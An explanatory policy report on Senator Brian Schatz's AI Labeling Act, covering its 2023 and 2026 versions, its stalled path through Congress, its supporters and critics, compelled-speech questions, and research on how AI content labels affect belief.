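# Brian Schatz's AI Labeling Act: its path through Congress, its reception and how it compares with other disclosure laws

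## What would the AI Labeling Act require, and how did it change between 2023 and 2026?

The AI Labeling Act is a United States Senate bill that would require companies to mark realistic images, video and audio made with artificial intelligence, and to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Its author, Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz, introduced the first version, which also covered written text, in July 2023 with Louisiana Republican John Kennedy. A much longer second version, the *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (S. 4915), followed in June 2026, cosponsored by Utah Republican John Curtis and Virginia Democrat Mark Warner. Neither version has become law.

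Schatz will be Senate majority whip in the Congress that meets in January 2027. *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026) also lists Warner among the new leaders. Schatz also sponsors a bill on disclosures by AI companies that is separate from the Labeling Act. Gold (2026) reported on it in September in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.

### Schatz's reasons for the bill

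The sponsors of both versions have cited a faked photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, which spread from Facebook to Twitter accounts with millions of followers on the morning of May 22, 2023. The S&P 500 share index fell about 0.3% and recovered quickly once news emerged that the picture was a hoax, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). The newspaper reported that the image's origin was still unclear, though people suspected AI and one researcher pointed to flaws such as a fence that merged into the crowd barriers. The release for the 2026 bill from Senator John Curtis's office, *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content*, states as fact that AI generated the picture.

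Telephone fraud is the other recurring example. In March 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned that a scammer could clone someone's voice from a short clip, then call that person's grandparent, claim to be in jail and plead for money. It advised people not to trust the voice and to call the relative back on a known number.

Such advice leaves the checking to the person who answers the phone. In a 2023 floor speech, which his office published as *Schatz Calls For AI-Generated Content To Be Clearly Labeled*, Senator Brian Schatz placed the burden "on the companies and not the consumers". He said people should not have to double-check everything, or read through code, to find out whether a machine made it. His examples were the Pentagon picture, the voice scams, fake advertisements that used Tom Hanks's likeness and doctored audio of elected officials.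 He argued that fraud was an old problem, but that AI had changed the speed and scale at which a con artist could commit it. He also thought labels would help companies that use AI win trust for their content, and he conceded that no single measure would be enough.

### How labels and provenance data work

The label Schatz described is a notice that a person can see or hear. Engineers have two main ways to add a disclosure that software can read. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, distinguishes metadata from watermarks. Metadata travels in the file alongside the content, like the date and camera model that a phone stores with each photo, while a watermark is in the content itself, in the pixels of an image or the sound of a recording. To make a hidden watermark, an encoder changes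 the content too slightly for people to notice, and a matching decoder can often recover the signal even after someone has edited the file.

Ordinary metadata is easy to alter. C2PA, an open industry standard, addresses this by adding a cryptographic signature to a file's provenance, the record of where the content came from and how it changed. Tampering with the record invalidates the signature. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), cautions that a valid signature does not prove the content true, since the viewer still has to decide whether to trust the signer. The signed record can also be deleted. Social media platforms routinely strip metadata when users upload files, according to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), and this removes the signed record too. NIST therefore sees some benefit in combining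 signed metadata with a robust watermark, because the watermark is likely to survive transfer between platforms and the metadata can hold further details for anyone who receives it.

Text is harder to mark. Young and colleagues note that signed metadata works only for text in formats that can hold it, such as PDF and Office files. Text watermarks are vulnerable to paraphrasing and work poorly on short passages.

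Lawmakers have not always distinguished between these techniques. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 bills and laws along with several policy documents, and found that some use "watermarking" only for hidden signals while others use it for nearly every way of tracing content. Neither version of Schatz's bill uses the word. The 2023 bill specified metadata, while the 2026 bill would require companies to "bind or embed" a machine-readable disclosure, which would allow both metadata and watermarks.

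### The 2023 bill

The *AI Labeling Act of 2023* (S. 2691) applied to any image, video, audio or text that generative AI had substantially created or modified in a way that materially altered the meaning a reasonable person would take from it. Adding a politician to a photograph of a riot would have required a label, but sharpening a photograph would not.

All such content had to carry a "clear and conspicuous" notice. Silent visual content needed a visual notice, audio an audible one, and video with sound both. The notice had to stand out from its surroundings, use understandable language and be unavoidable. For images, video and audio, the metadata also had to identify the content as AI-generated, name the tool and give the date and time. The disclosure had to be permanent or hard to remove, where technically feasible. This applied to text too, although people can copy text without copying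 the notice.

The bill would also have required a developer to prohibit its users and licensees (the businesses that build products on its system) by contract from removing disclosures, and to have them certify that they would not. If the developer had reason to believe that one of them had removed a disclosure anyway, it would have had to end that customer's access. Licensees would have had the same duties with respect to their own users. The FTC would have enforced these duties against the companies, treating a violation as a breach of one of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices.

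The bill imposed no duties on platforms. It directed NIST to form a working group within 90 days of enactment. The group then had a year to publish standards to help platforms detect AI-made images, video and audio, along with recommendations on text.

### The 2026 bill

Schatz and his new cosponsors kept the label, the FTC's role and the working group, but changed much of the rest. The 2026 bill no longer requires labels on AI-generated text, and the working group would only make recommendations about it. The sponsors' release gives no reason for this change, though the technical difficulty of marking text is a plausible one. The bill also replaces the contract and cut-off duties with duties for large platforms and a ban on faking disclosures or dealing in tools that defeat them. In a statement from his office (2026), Senator Mark Warner called the result a "disclosure and anti-circumvention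 model".

**Covered content.** The definition is narrower than in 2023. AI must still have materially changed the meaning of an image, video or recording, but a reasonable person must now also believe that the content did not come from generative AI. A photorealistic fake of a burning Pentagon meets both conditions. A cartoon with the glossy look that people associate with AI does not, because a reasonable person would recognize it as AI-generated. A cartoon that passes for hand-drawn is a harder case. Few viewers would think it showed a real event, but the test concerns how the content was made, and a viewer who thinks a person drew it has made the mistake that the definition describes. Schatz's summary in the sponsors' release, "if any digital content is made by AI, it should be labeled", is much broader than the bill.

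**Providers.** The company that offers the AI system would owe four duties for covered content:

- put a clear and conspicuous label in the content itself, accessible to people with disabilities where that is feasible;
- bind or embed a machine-readable disclosure that identifies the AI-made content, the system and its version, and the date and time, with no need to include the user's personal information;
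- make sure that users and large platforms can detect the content without undue expense, by directing them to a widely available tool or, where none exists, supplying one;
- help large platforms to meet their own obligations.

Content that a company makes solely for internal research and development is exempt.

The bill's platform rules would apply to public websites and apps whose main business is letting users share or search content, such as social networks and search engines. A platform would be covered if it had at least 10 million unique monthly US users at any point in the previous 12 months, or more than $1.5 billion in gross revenue in its last tax year. It would have to clearly flag covered content that arrives with a machine-readable disclosure, but would not have to look for AI content without one. It could not remove or tamper with the disclosure, a rule aimed at platforms that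 strip metadata on upload, and it would have to let users pass on provenance information with whatever they share. It would also have to make a good-faith effort, using strategies that the FTC recommends, to counter the "liar's dividend", the benefit someone gains by falsely dismissing real content as AI-generated.

An ordinary telephone call does not pass through any such platform, so protection against a voice-cloning scam would depend on whatever label the cloning tool had put into the audio.

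Anyone who offers an AI chatbot would have to disclose that it is one. As in the 2023 bill, the FTC would enforce this requirement and the duties of providers and platforms, but it would also gain some room to adjust them. It could make exceptions, such as for trivial pieces of content, and name technical standards as a safe harbor, so that a company following them would count as compliant.

The bill's anti-circumvention rule applies to everyone. It bars people from knowingly adding a false disclosure, or other false information about provenance, if they intend to deceive or are substantially likely to. They also may not knowingly distribute, for financial benefit, covered content that lacks its disclosure or genuine content that has one. Finally, they may not make, import or offer tools that they promote for removing or faking disclosures.

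These prohibitions do not cover removing a label by itself. Someone who crops the label off a fake picture and posts it for political effect, with no money involved, seems to break none of them unless they also add a false account of where the picture came from. The 2023 bill would at least have required the provider to end that person's access.

Nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions are exempt from most of the rule, but not from the ban on tools. They can lose the exemption if they repeatedly break the rule for gain. Researchers may remove or add disclosures in good faith to test how robust they are. Lawful police and intelligence work is also exempt.

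The US Attorney General, state attorneys general and other authorized state officials could sue violators. So could a provider or large platform harmed by a violation. A person who was deceived by a fake, or whose face appeared in it, could not sue under the bill. Damages could reach $2,500 for each act, device, product or service, or $25,000 for each violation, and a court could triple them for a repeat offense within three years of a judgment. The lower figure could matter more to a business that sells label-stripping software, since a thousand sales might in principle cost it $2.5 million. A court could reduce or waive damages for someone who had no reason to know they were breaking the law.

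### Problems in the 2026 wording

No court or agency has interpreted this language. On a plain reading, the covered-content test is the hardest part to apply. The provider has to label an image when the system produces it, but whether the image needs a label depends on how people later interpret it, which can depend on a caption the provider never sees. The same image of a flooded street might be a film storyboard in one place and a false news report in another. A cautious company would probably label everything, since a truthful label on content outside the definition breaks no rule. The narrow definition would then have little practical effect, and viewers would see labels on many harmless pictures. This concern may be why the bill would have the working group study how to inform consumers without overwhelming them.

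The law could also cover less content as the public grows more suspicious. Its test depends on a reasonable person believing that no AI was involved, and people used to realistic AI images may stop believing that about anything. The working group would have to supply examples of realistic AI content that needs no label, which might settle some of this, but only after the fact.

Read literally, the chatbot duty does not cover chatbots that produce only text. The bill defines a chatbot as a kind of generative AI system, a generative AI system as one that creates or modifies digital content, and digital content as images, video and audio. The exclusion looks accidental, since the definition of a chatbot mentions textual conversation, and a court might well read the duty to include text-only chatbots. Chatbots that also speak or make pictures are covered in any case. The 2023 bill did not have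 this gap because its definition of a generative AI system included text.

Two important terms are undefined. "Provider" could mean the developer of a model, the company that builds an app on it, or both. The 2023 bill gave developers and licensees separate duties. "Clear and conspicuous" no longer has the detailed criteria it had in 2023, so it is unclear whether a small mark in the corner of a video would be enough.

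The bill also gives no start date, and an American statute without one ordinarily takes effect on the day it becomes law. But the machine-readable disclosure has to conform to or work with standards from the FTC and the working group. NIST would have 90 days to set up the group, which would then have a year to publish. Providers could thus be required to make the disclosure for about 15 months before the standards existed, with no interim rule to follow. The visible label does not depend on those standards, and the FTC could in theory enforce it from the first day.

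## How far did the bill get in Congress?

Neither version of the AI Labeling Act has got out of committee. A new Senate bill goes first to the committee that handles its subject, where the chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing or a vote. Most bills get neither. If the committee approves a bill, it still needs time on the Senate floor, and ending debate there usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. The House also has to pass the same text before the bill can go to the president. A bill that hasn't passed both chambers by the end of a two-year Congress expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it under a new number and start over.

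### The first attempt, 2023 to 2025

U.S. Senate records show that Schatz and Kennedy introduced the first bill on July 27, 2023, and that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. They didn't announce it until October 24, when Axios described them as trying to drum up support. Several unions had already endorsed it by then, but a Senate bill history from May 2024 still lists Kennedy as the only cosponsor.

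Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced an identical bill in the House (H.R. 6466) on November 21, 2023. In *Kean Introduces Bill to Provide More Transparency on AI-Generated Content* (2023), his office presented the bill as a response to events at Westfield High School in New Jersey, where students had allegedly used AI to make fake pornographic images of other students. Kean said he had spoken with families involved and wanted to prevent anything like it from happening again.

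A labeling law seems unlikely to have done that, because a fake nude of a classmate is humiliating even when a label tells viewers it is fake. Congress later addressed this harm more directly. A law that President Trump signed in May 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026).

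House leaders sent Kean's bill to two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology. Three days later, Energy and Commerce referred it to its subcommittee on innovation, data and commerce, the last action listed for the bill. By August 2024 it had two cosponsors, Florida Republican Carlos Gimenez and New Jersey Democrat Mikie Sherrill.

The published histories of the two bills record no hearing or vote. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, more than 17 months after Schatz introduced his. In a tracker of AI bills from that Congress, the law firm Steptoe had rated the Labeling Act "Possible movement" and a bill on AI's environmental impacts "Not Likely".

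### The second attempt, 2026

Schatz introduced the longer version on June 24, 2026, and Senator Mark Warner's office announced it the next day. Curtis replaced Kennedy as the Republican sponsor. It isn't clear why Kennedy did not sponsor this version. He remained interested in AI, and in September he was preparing a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI systems, as Stanciuc reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

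The bill went back to the Commerce Committee, of which Schatz is a senior member. On August 3 Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed it as "Introduced", with Curtis and Warner as the other sponsors. The tracker showed no House number for the bill, though it gives one for bills that have a House counterpart. A page on the tracking site PolicySoup, *A bill to require disclosures for covered AI-generated content*, also listed it as in committee. It appears to have stayed there, with no sign by early December of a hearing, a vote, a House companion or a place in a larger package.

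A requirement similar to Schatz's chatbot rule, but limited to minors, has advanced further in a separate bill. In June the House passed the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety that would require chatbots to tell minors they are talking to an AI system. Schatz's rule would apply to users of any age. The Senate would still have to approve the package.

### Rival bills and a crowded calendar

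There is no public record of anyone blocking either version, so any explanation for the lack of progress is an inference. The simplest is that most AI bills stall. Steptoe's list, which the firm describes as a selection, includes more than 70 AI bills. Only one had been enacted, the 2025 law on sexual images, and only a few others had passed one chamber. Bullis, in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026), also counted dozens of bills across the House and Senate. It is not unusual for a bill to sit in committee for five months of an election year, so the lack of progress is weak evidence of opposition.

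The 2023 bill had much more time. Almost from the start, the same committee also had a competing bill, the *Advisory for AI-Generated Content Act* (listed by LegiList), which Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts introduced in September 2023. Neither bill went further than its referral to the committee.

By 2026 lawmakers had several competing proposals for telling people about AI content, and they disagreed on who should have to do it:

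- Kean himself had joined two Democrats, Josh Gottheimer and Sam Liccardo, on the Spot the Fakes Act. It would put the duty to label on whoever owns or controls the content, rather than on the AI provider.
- The *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act*, which Congress Docket dates to April 2026, would have NIST set up task forces on technical standards and would require disclosures on AI-made audio and visual content.
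- Zoe Lofgren, the top Democrat on the House science committee, introduced a bill for a voluntary pilot on the same day as Schatz's bill. According to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren Introduces Legislation Aimed at Improving AI Labeling Practices* (2026), NIST would first evaluate how and when companies should tell users that they are dealing with AI.
- In the Senate, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had her own bill on provenance standards, the COPIED Act.

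This could have hurt Schatz's bill in two ways, though neither effect is documented. House members who wanted labels had other bills to support, which may be why nobody introduced his in the House. The Commerce Committee's senior Democrat also had a reason to press for a different text. The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, had no general objection to working on AI with these sponsors. He joined Schatz and Curtis on a bill about children's use of chatbots, according to the committee's announcement, *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control*.

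Bills about AI images have advanced when they concern a person who has been harmed or copied. The Senate passed a bill in January 2026 to let people sue over sexual deepfakes. In June the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over AI replicas of their voice and likeness, according to LegiScan's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*. A labeling law mainly benefits the public at large, so it has a less obvious group of supporters, which may have made it easier to put off. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because those two bills also went through a different committee.

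### The dispute over state AI laws

While the 2026 bill was pending, Congress and the White House were arguing over whether states should regulate AI at all. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order intended to stop them, which threatened to withhold federal funds from states that went ahead. The White House repeated the demand in March 2026 in its National AI Policy Framework, which called for uniform national rules and warned that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation.

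Schatz responded the following week with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would prevent the order from taking effect. Five other Democratic senators joined him, and five House Democrats introduced a companion bill, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*. He said that Congress had a responsibility to get the technology right, but that states should not be punished for acting "in the meantime". That reads as an objection to removing state laws before Congress has replaced them, and it leaves open whether he would accept a strong federal law that overrode them.

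Schatz's labeling bill has no express preemption clause, meaning no provision that says it displaces state law. A court could still find that it displaced a particular state rule by implication, for instance if a company could not obey both. One sentence in the U.S. Senate text lets authorized state officials continue to bring proceedings in state court over violations of state law. But that sentence applies only to its own subsection, which covers suits by state officials other than attorneys general, so it doesn't settle how the rest of the bill relates to state law. Most state labeling rules would probably survive alongside the federal one.

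The federal bill would add to a company's obligations without removing any, which is a drawback for companies that want a single national rule. Bloomberg Law counted four states with laws on provenance data by June 2026: California, Utah, Washington and Connecticut. California's law, for example, requires the hidden disclosure to include a unique identifier, which Schatz's bill does not specifically require. A company could comply with both by including everything that either law requires, and it could probably handle many of the other differences the same way. But it would still have to follow changes in each state's law and face separate penalties there.

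Other proposals offered companies more relief from state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would override state AI laws, but would also give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The NO FAKES Act, as introduced, would displace state laws on digital replicas, except for rights to sue that already existed on January 2, 2025. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most advanced AI models, had a narrower clause that applied to state rules on transparency about catastrophic risks, so it might not have affected labeling laws.

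The labeling bill's lack of a preemption clause gives industry less reason to push for the bill and may make it less appealing to Republicans who share the White House's view. But there is no documented case of a senator refusing to support the bill on those grounds, and the dispute over preemption can't explain the failure of the 2023 bill, which lapsed eleven months before the executive order. Preemption could matter more in future if party leaders agree to federal AI rules in exchange for limits on state ones. That deal might well include a labeling requirement, along with a preemption clause that Schatz did not write.

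### The bill's chances in the next Congress

S. 4915 will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it in the few weeks that remain, which is very unlikely. If it lapses, Schatz can introduce the same text again.

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the November 2026 elections, so the next version of the bill would start in a friendlier Congress. As majority whip, Schatz will help round up votes for the party's priorities. A Democrat will also replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, and Cantwell is the obvious candidate. She has sponsored a provenance bill, so she probably considers the subject important, but she may prefer to advance her own bill or add parts of Schatz's to it. In October she published a broader set of principles for AI regulation, which Roll Call covered in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in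 AI safety framework* (2026). In the House, Lofgren would be in line to chair the science committee, which shared jurisdiction over Kean's bill in 2023. Her own proposal favors a voluntary trial.

Even with control of both houses, the bill's supporters would probably still need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republican support such as Curtis's would matter. President Trump could also veto the bill. His views on a federal labeling law are unclear. He rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had called for labeling and provenance standards, but that order covered many other subjects, and he has since objected mainly to state regulation.

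The bill also competes for attention within the Democratic Party. Senate Democrats were debating in November how to set rules for AI quickly, and one senator proposed a select committee to do so, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). A new committee could speed up AI legislation, but it might take the subject away from the Commerce Committee, where Schatz has seniority.

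By the autumn, Schatz's attention had moved toward larger dangers from AI. He, Warner and Andy Kim of New Jersey tried to force a Senate vote on a bill that would create an AI safety board in the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the government before releasing them. In an interview just afterward for *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026), Schatz argued that regulation was needed to reduce the risk of catastrophe. He can pursue both causes, and the labeling bill was barely three months old at the time. Still, two of its three sponsors pushed the safety board bill on the Senate floor that autumn instead, and it is uncertain whether labeling will be among the first things they ask a Democratic Senate to pass.

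## Who supported the bill, and what did its critics say?

Unions, artists' groups and consumer advocates have endorsed both versions of the bill. Most critics, including the free-speech groups and think tanks discussed below, were writing about labeling mandates in general or about state laws, but their arguments apply to Schatz's bill to varying degrees. Reclaim the Net, an outlet that campaigns on online speech, did attack the 2026 bill directly.

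### The supporters and their reasons

In 2023 the bill's backers included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guild of America and the American Federation of Teachers, according to Axios (2023). In 2026 Senator John Curtis's office listed 15 supporters, which did not include the teachers' union. Four are unions or union bodies: SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guild of America East, the stage and film crews' union IATSE, and the AFL-CIO's department for professional employees. Six represent voice actors, authors, composers, songwriters and rights holders. The other five are consumer and civic groups, including Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Consumer Federation of America.

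The creative groups want labels partly to protect their livelihoods. Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors, said in the 2026 release that voice actors were already hearing their voices cloned without disclosure, and that transparency would preserve the value of human performance. The Authors Guild (2023) said it backed the first bill to promote transparency, accountability and informed decisions, and to preserve human creativity and jobs. It also complained that developers were using copyrighted works without permission or payment. A joint statement by three music groups, Society of Composers & Lyricists' *SCL Applauds Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy* (2023), made the same complaint in nearly the same words, so the endorsements were probably coordinated. Both statements called for "Consent, Credit, and Compensation". A label would provide none of these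 to the people whose work trained the system, though it might help buyers who prefer human work find it.

The Authors Guild endorsed the bill in 2026. Its chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, said that readers deserve to know whether a human author or a machine wrote what they are reading. But the 2026 version's labeling duty doesn't cover text, so a novel written entirely by AI would need no label, although a synthetic voice reading it aloud might. The Guild may have had the 2023 version in mind.

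The bill would help songwriters more, but perhaps less than they expect. The company behind a music generator would probably have to label songs that pass for human-made. Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026) points out that the bill does not name streaming services. A service that gets its catalog from record distributors rather than users might not count as a covered platform. That would be a large gap, because one such service, Deezer, reported in April that about 44% of its new uploads were fully AI-generated.

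Consumer groups are mainly concerned about deception. In Public Citizen's statement on the 2023 bill, *Bipartisan Bill Is “Crucial Guardrail” Against Dangerous Misuses of Generative AI*, Richard Anthony cited fake videos of political leaders, fraudulent celebrity endorsements and robocalls that imitate relatives. The group's J.B. Branch argued in 2026 that people shouldn't have to "play detective" whenever they open a text or watch a video. The 2026 definition fits these concerns better than it fits the artists', since it covers only realistic content that could mislead someone about how it was made.

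### The technology industry

No AI developer, social media platform or technology trade association is on the 2026 list. The industry has made no widely reported statement for or against the bill, perhaps only because companies have not yet had to take a position.

Many of these companies already label some AI content by choice. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn require users to disclose realistic synthetic content and usually label what their own tools produce. Several platforms have also adopted C2PA, the standard for signed provenance data. The bill would make some of these practices a legal duty and shift the first step in labeling from the person who uploads a picture to the company whose system made it.

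Companies that support a technical standard do not necessarily support a mandate. In *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, a report for the technology policy think tank Center for Data Innovation, Lisinska and Castro (2024) list Adobe, Google, Meta and Microsoft as backers of the C2PA standard. They use that support to argue for voluntary rather than compulsory labels. The report discusses Senator Pete Ricketts's competing bill but not Schatz's.

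Music companies have also acted without waiting for Congress. According to Music Business Worldwide, Tidal announced in June that it would put an "AI" badge on wholly AI-generated tracks and stop paying royalties on them, and Apple Music asks record labels and distributors to declare AI use. Universal, Sony, Warner Music and Spotify backed the NO FAKES Act in 2026, but none of them is listed as a supporter of the Labeling Act. Unlike an AI label, a legal right over voices and likenesses would give record companies something to enforce.

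### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argued in *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) that some labeling bills would turn developers and users into "government mouthpieces". Reclaim the Net's opinion piece argued that the 2026 bill itself would compel speech. FIRE (2025) had already objected to mandatory watermarks on AI art, and argued that laws against fraud, forgery and defamation cover most of the harms that worry legislators. But those laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt, and only if the authorities can find the culprit, whereas a label could warn the victim beforehand.

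The American Civil Liberties Union's Vermont branch made a narrower argument in testimony on a state bill about election deepfakes. Its advocacy director, Schilling (2025), said a broad labeling rule for non-commercial AI speech was unlikely to survive strict scrutiny. That test requires the government to show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than necessary.

In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2025) permanently barred California from enforcing AB 2839, which let people sue social media users who shared "materially deceptive" AI content about elections. The law exempted satire only if the satirist added a disclaimer. Christopher Kohls, who makes AI parodies of politicians, challenged it in *Kohls v. Bonta*, and the satirical website the Babylon Bee also sued. The Campaign Legal Center (2025) filed a brief defending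 disclaimers, arguing that voters have an interest in being informed. Judge John Mendez accepted that election integrity was a compelling interest but found that California had less restrictive ways to protect it, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025).

Mendez also considered the disclaimer requirement separately, writing that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". Under the size rules, it would have filled a phone's whole screen, according to an analysis from AEI, a think tank. When the law passed, Terr, in *FIRE statement on California's 'deceptive media' law*, had compared the requirement to making a comedian announce every joke in advance. A federal judge in Hawaii, Schatz's home state, struck down a similar election law in January 2026 after another Babylon Bee lawsuit, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii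 Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026).

Both laws regulated people who distribute political content, whereas Schatz's labeling duty falls on the companies that offer the AI systems. That difference could matter a great deal, because courts are more lenient about factual disclosures in commerce. Under a test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, the government may require a business to give purely factual, uncontroversial information about what it offers, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* cites a federal appeals court decision that let regulators require country-of-origin information for meat. A supporter of the bill could argue that "made with AI" is the same kind of fact about a product.

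FIRE disagrees, arguing that this exception covers speech proposing a commercial transaction and that no recognized exception would allow a blanket rule for AI content. It also points to *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report on their content moderation. Courts therefore don't automatically apply the looser test when a law requires companies to speak. In a dispute over two California climate disclosure laws, a court applied that test to only one law, though it declined to suspend either while the case continued, according to Latham & Watkins' *Federal Court Rejects Preliminary Injunction Against California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2025).

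Placing the duty on providers helps the bill's chances, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the provider still has to embed the label in the user's picture. If a satirist made a photorealistic image of a senator asleep on a pile of cash, the label would affect the joke the same way whether the satirist or the software company added it. The bill has no exemption for satire, art or news.

The satirist could probably crop out the label and post the picture without making money from it. A business like the Babylon Bee could not safely remove the label, because the Senate text is stricter about distribution for financial benefit. This comes close to ordering commercial publishers to carry the label, so *Kohls* would be a much more relevant precedent for them. Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, expects courts to apply strict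 scrutiny to a New York bill that would require news outlets to disclose substantial AI use. The same reasoning could apply to a newspaper that publishes an AI illustration after cropping out the label.

The 2026 text reduces the burden in some ways. An obviously artificial parody falls outside the definition of covered content. The bill sets no minimum size for the label, so regulators could accept one that leaves the picture readable. The FTC could also add an exception for satire. Courts could not use the bill to impose a prior restraint, an order that blocks publication before it happens, but this protection would not help someone who objects to the label itself.

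The hidden disclosure is probably easier to defend than the visible one because it doesn't interrupt what the audience sees, although FIRE objects to compelled metadata too. The chatbot notice is also a better candidate for the looser test, since it is a plain statement by a company about its own product. FIRE objects that such notices also cover ordinary, low-risk conversations where nobody needs a warning. Schatz's bill would require them in those conversations unless the FTC makes exceptions.

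*Does the First Amendment Protect AI Generated Speech?* (2024), a comment on the 2023 bill in The Regulatory Review, presented labeling as a possible middle ground between keeping generative AI out of public debate and leaving it unrestricted. That is the best general reply to the compelled-speech objection. According to First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?*, journalism professors Daxton Stewart and Jeremy Littau found strong constitutional protection even for false political speech. If legislators can't ban most political deepfakes, a disclosure rule is one of their few remaining options, though *Kohls* shows that it has to be much less burdensome than California's.

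The duties on platforms raise a separate issue under Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California also blocked a companion state law, AB 2655, in its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), because that law conflicted with Section 230. Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, but Congress is free to change it. Schatz's bill doesn't mention Section 230, so a platform might still invoke it, and a court would have to decide how the two federal laws interact.

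### Removing labels and avoiding them

The most practical objection is that labels will be missing from the content that matters most. Lisinska and Castro note that basic editing can remove a visible mark and more advanced techniques can defeat a hidden one. A fraudster can also choose an open-source model that adds no mark, or a service in a country without a labeling law. Lisinska and Castro conclude that labels best suit safe content, where a missing label does little harm. If people rely on labels to spot dangerous content, they may trust it when the label is missing.

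A labeling law could still be useful even if it didn't stop determined criminals. The sponsors' release mentions fake pictures of President Trump being arrested, which millions of people saw. Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, made the best-known set with Midjourney, a commercial image generator. He said they were AI pictures when he posted them, but they then spread without that explanation. A label inside the images would have had a good chance of staying with them, at least until someone cropped it out.

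Schatz and his cosponsors anticipated part of this objection by including rules in the 2026 bill on label-removal tools and on platforms that strip disclosures. Lisinska and Castro also complain that each company's watermark needs its own detector. The bill's working group would have to consider how to make labels work across platforms and software. But the bill has no specific rule for models that people can download. Someone who runs one on a home computer can often switch off the step that adds a label, and it is unclear who the "provider" would then be. The bill covers foreign commerce, but the FTC would struggle to enforce it against an anonymous developer abroad.

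The objection is therefore much stronger for some of the sponsors' examples than for others. A professional voice-cloning scammer has a strong reason to look for an unlabeled tool, unlike someone who makes a striking picture for fun that strangers then pass around as news.

### Whether "AI or not" is the right question

Viewers usually want to know whether to believe a picture, but a label only shows how it was made. Lisinska and Castro argue that the distinction between AI and human content is misleading, since a human impersonator can record a fake speech and an AI system can write an accurate report. They worry that audiences will distrust the accurate report because of its label. FIRE adds that if most AI content is labeled, people may assume that an unlabeled fake is genuine.

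Meta had a similar problem when it labeled pictures "Made with AI". Höltervennhoff and colleagues recount that users complained the company had wrongly flagged their images, and it hurriedly changed the label to "AI Info". The 2026 bill's definition should prevent some of these disputes because it excludes edits that don't materially change an image's meaning. But if cautious providers label everything, platforms would have little basis for telling a retouched portrait from a fabricated one.

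Experiments give both sides some support. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from late 2023 with 7,579 Americans in total. Each person saw one social media post, with or without a label, containing a misleading AI image that had circulated in real life. On average, labels reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second, both small effects by the usual convention. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-Generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, while one describing the media as manipulated reduced it by 0.27. In both experiments, the plain label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share the post.

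Every image in those experiments was both AI-made and misleading, so the results can't show how labels affect other content. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested that with 1,354 people, about half from the United States and half from the European Union. Participants judged 24 simulated posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and the last saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

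Labels helped a little with the posts they were meant for, false claims illustrated with AI images. Participants correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. They seemed to use the presence or absence of a label to judge whether the claim was true. The groups with labels scored 0.41 on a standard measure of how well people tell true from false, and the group without them scored 0.47.

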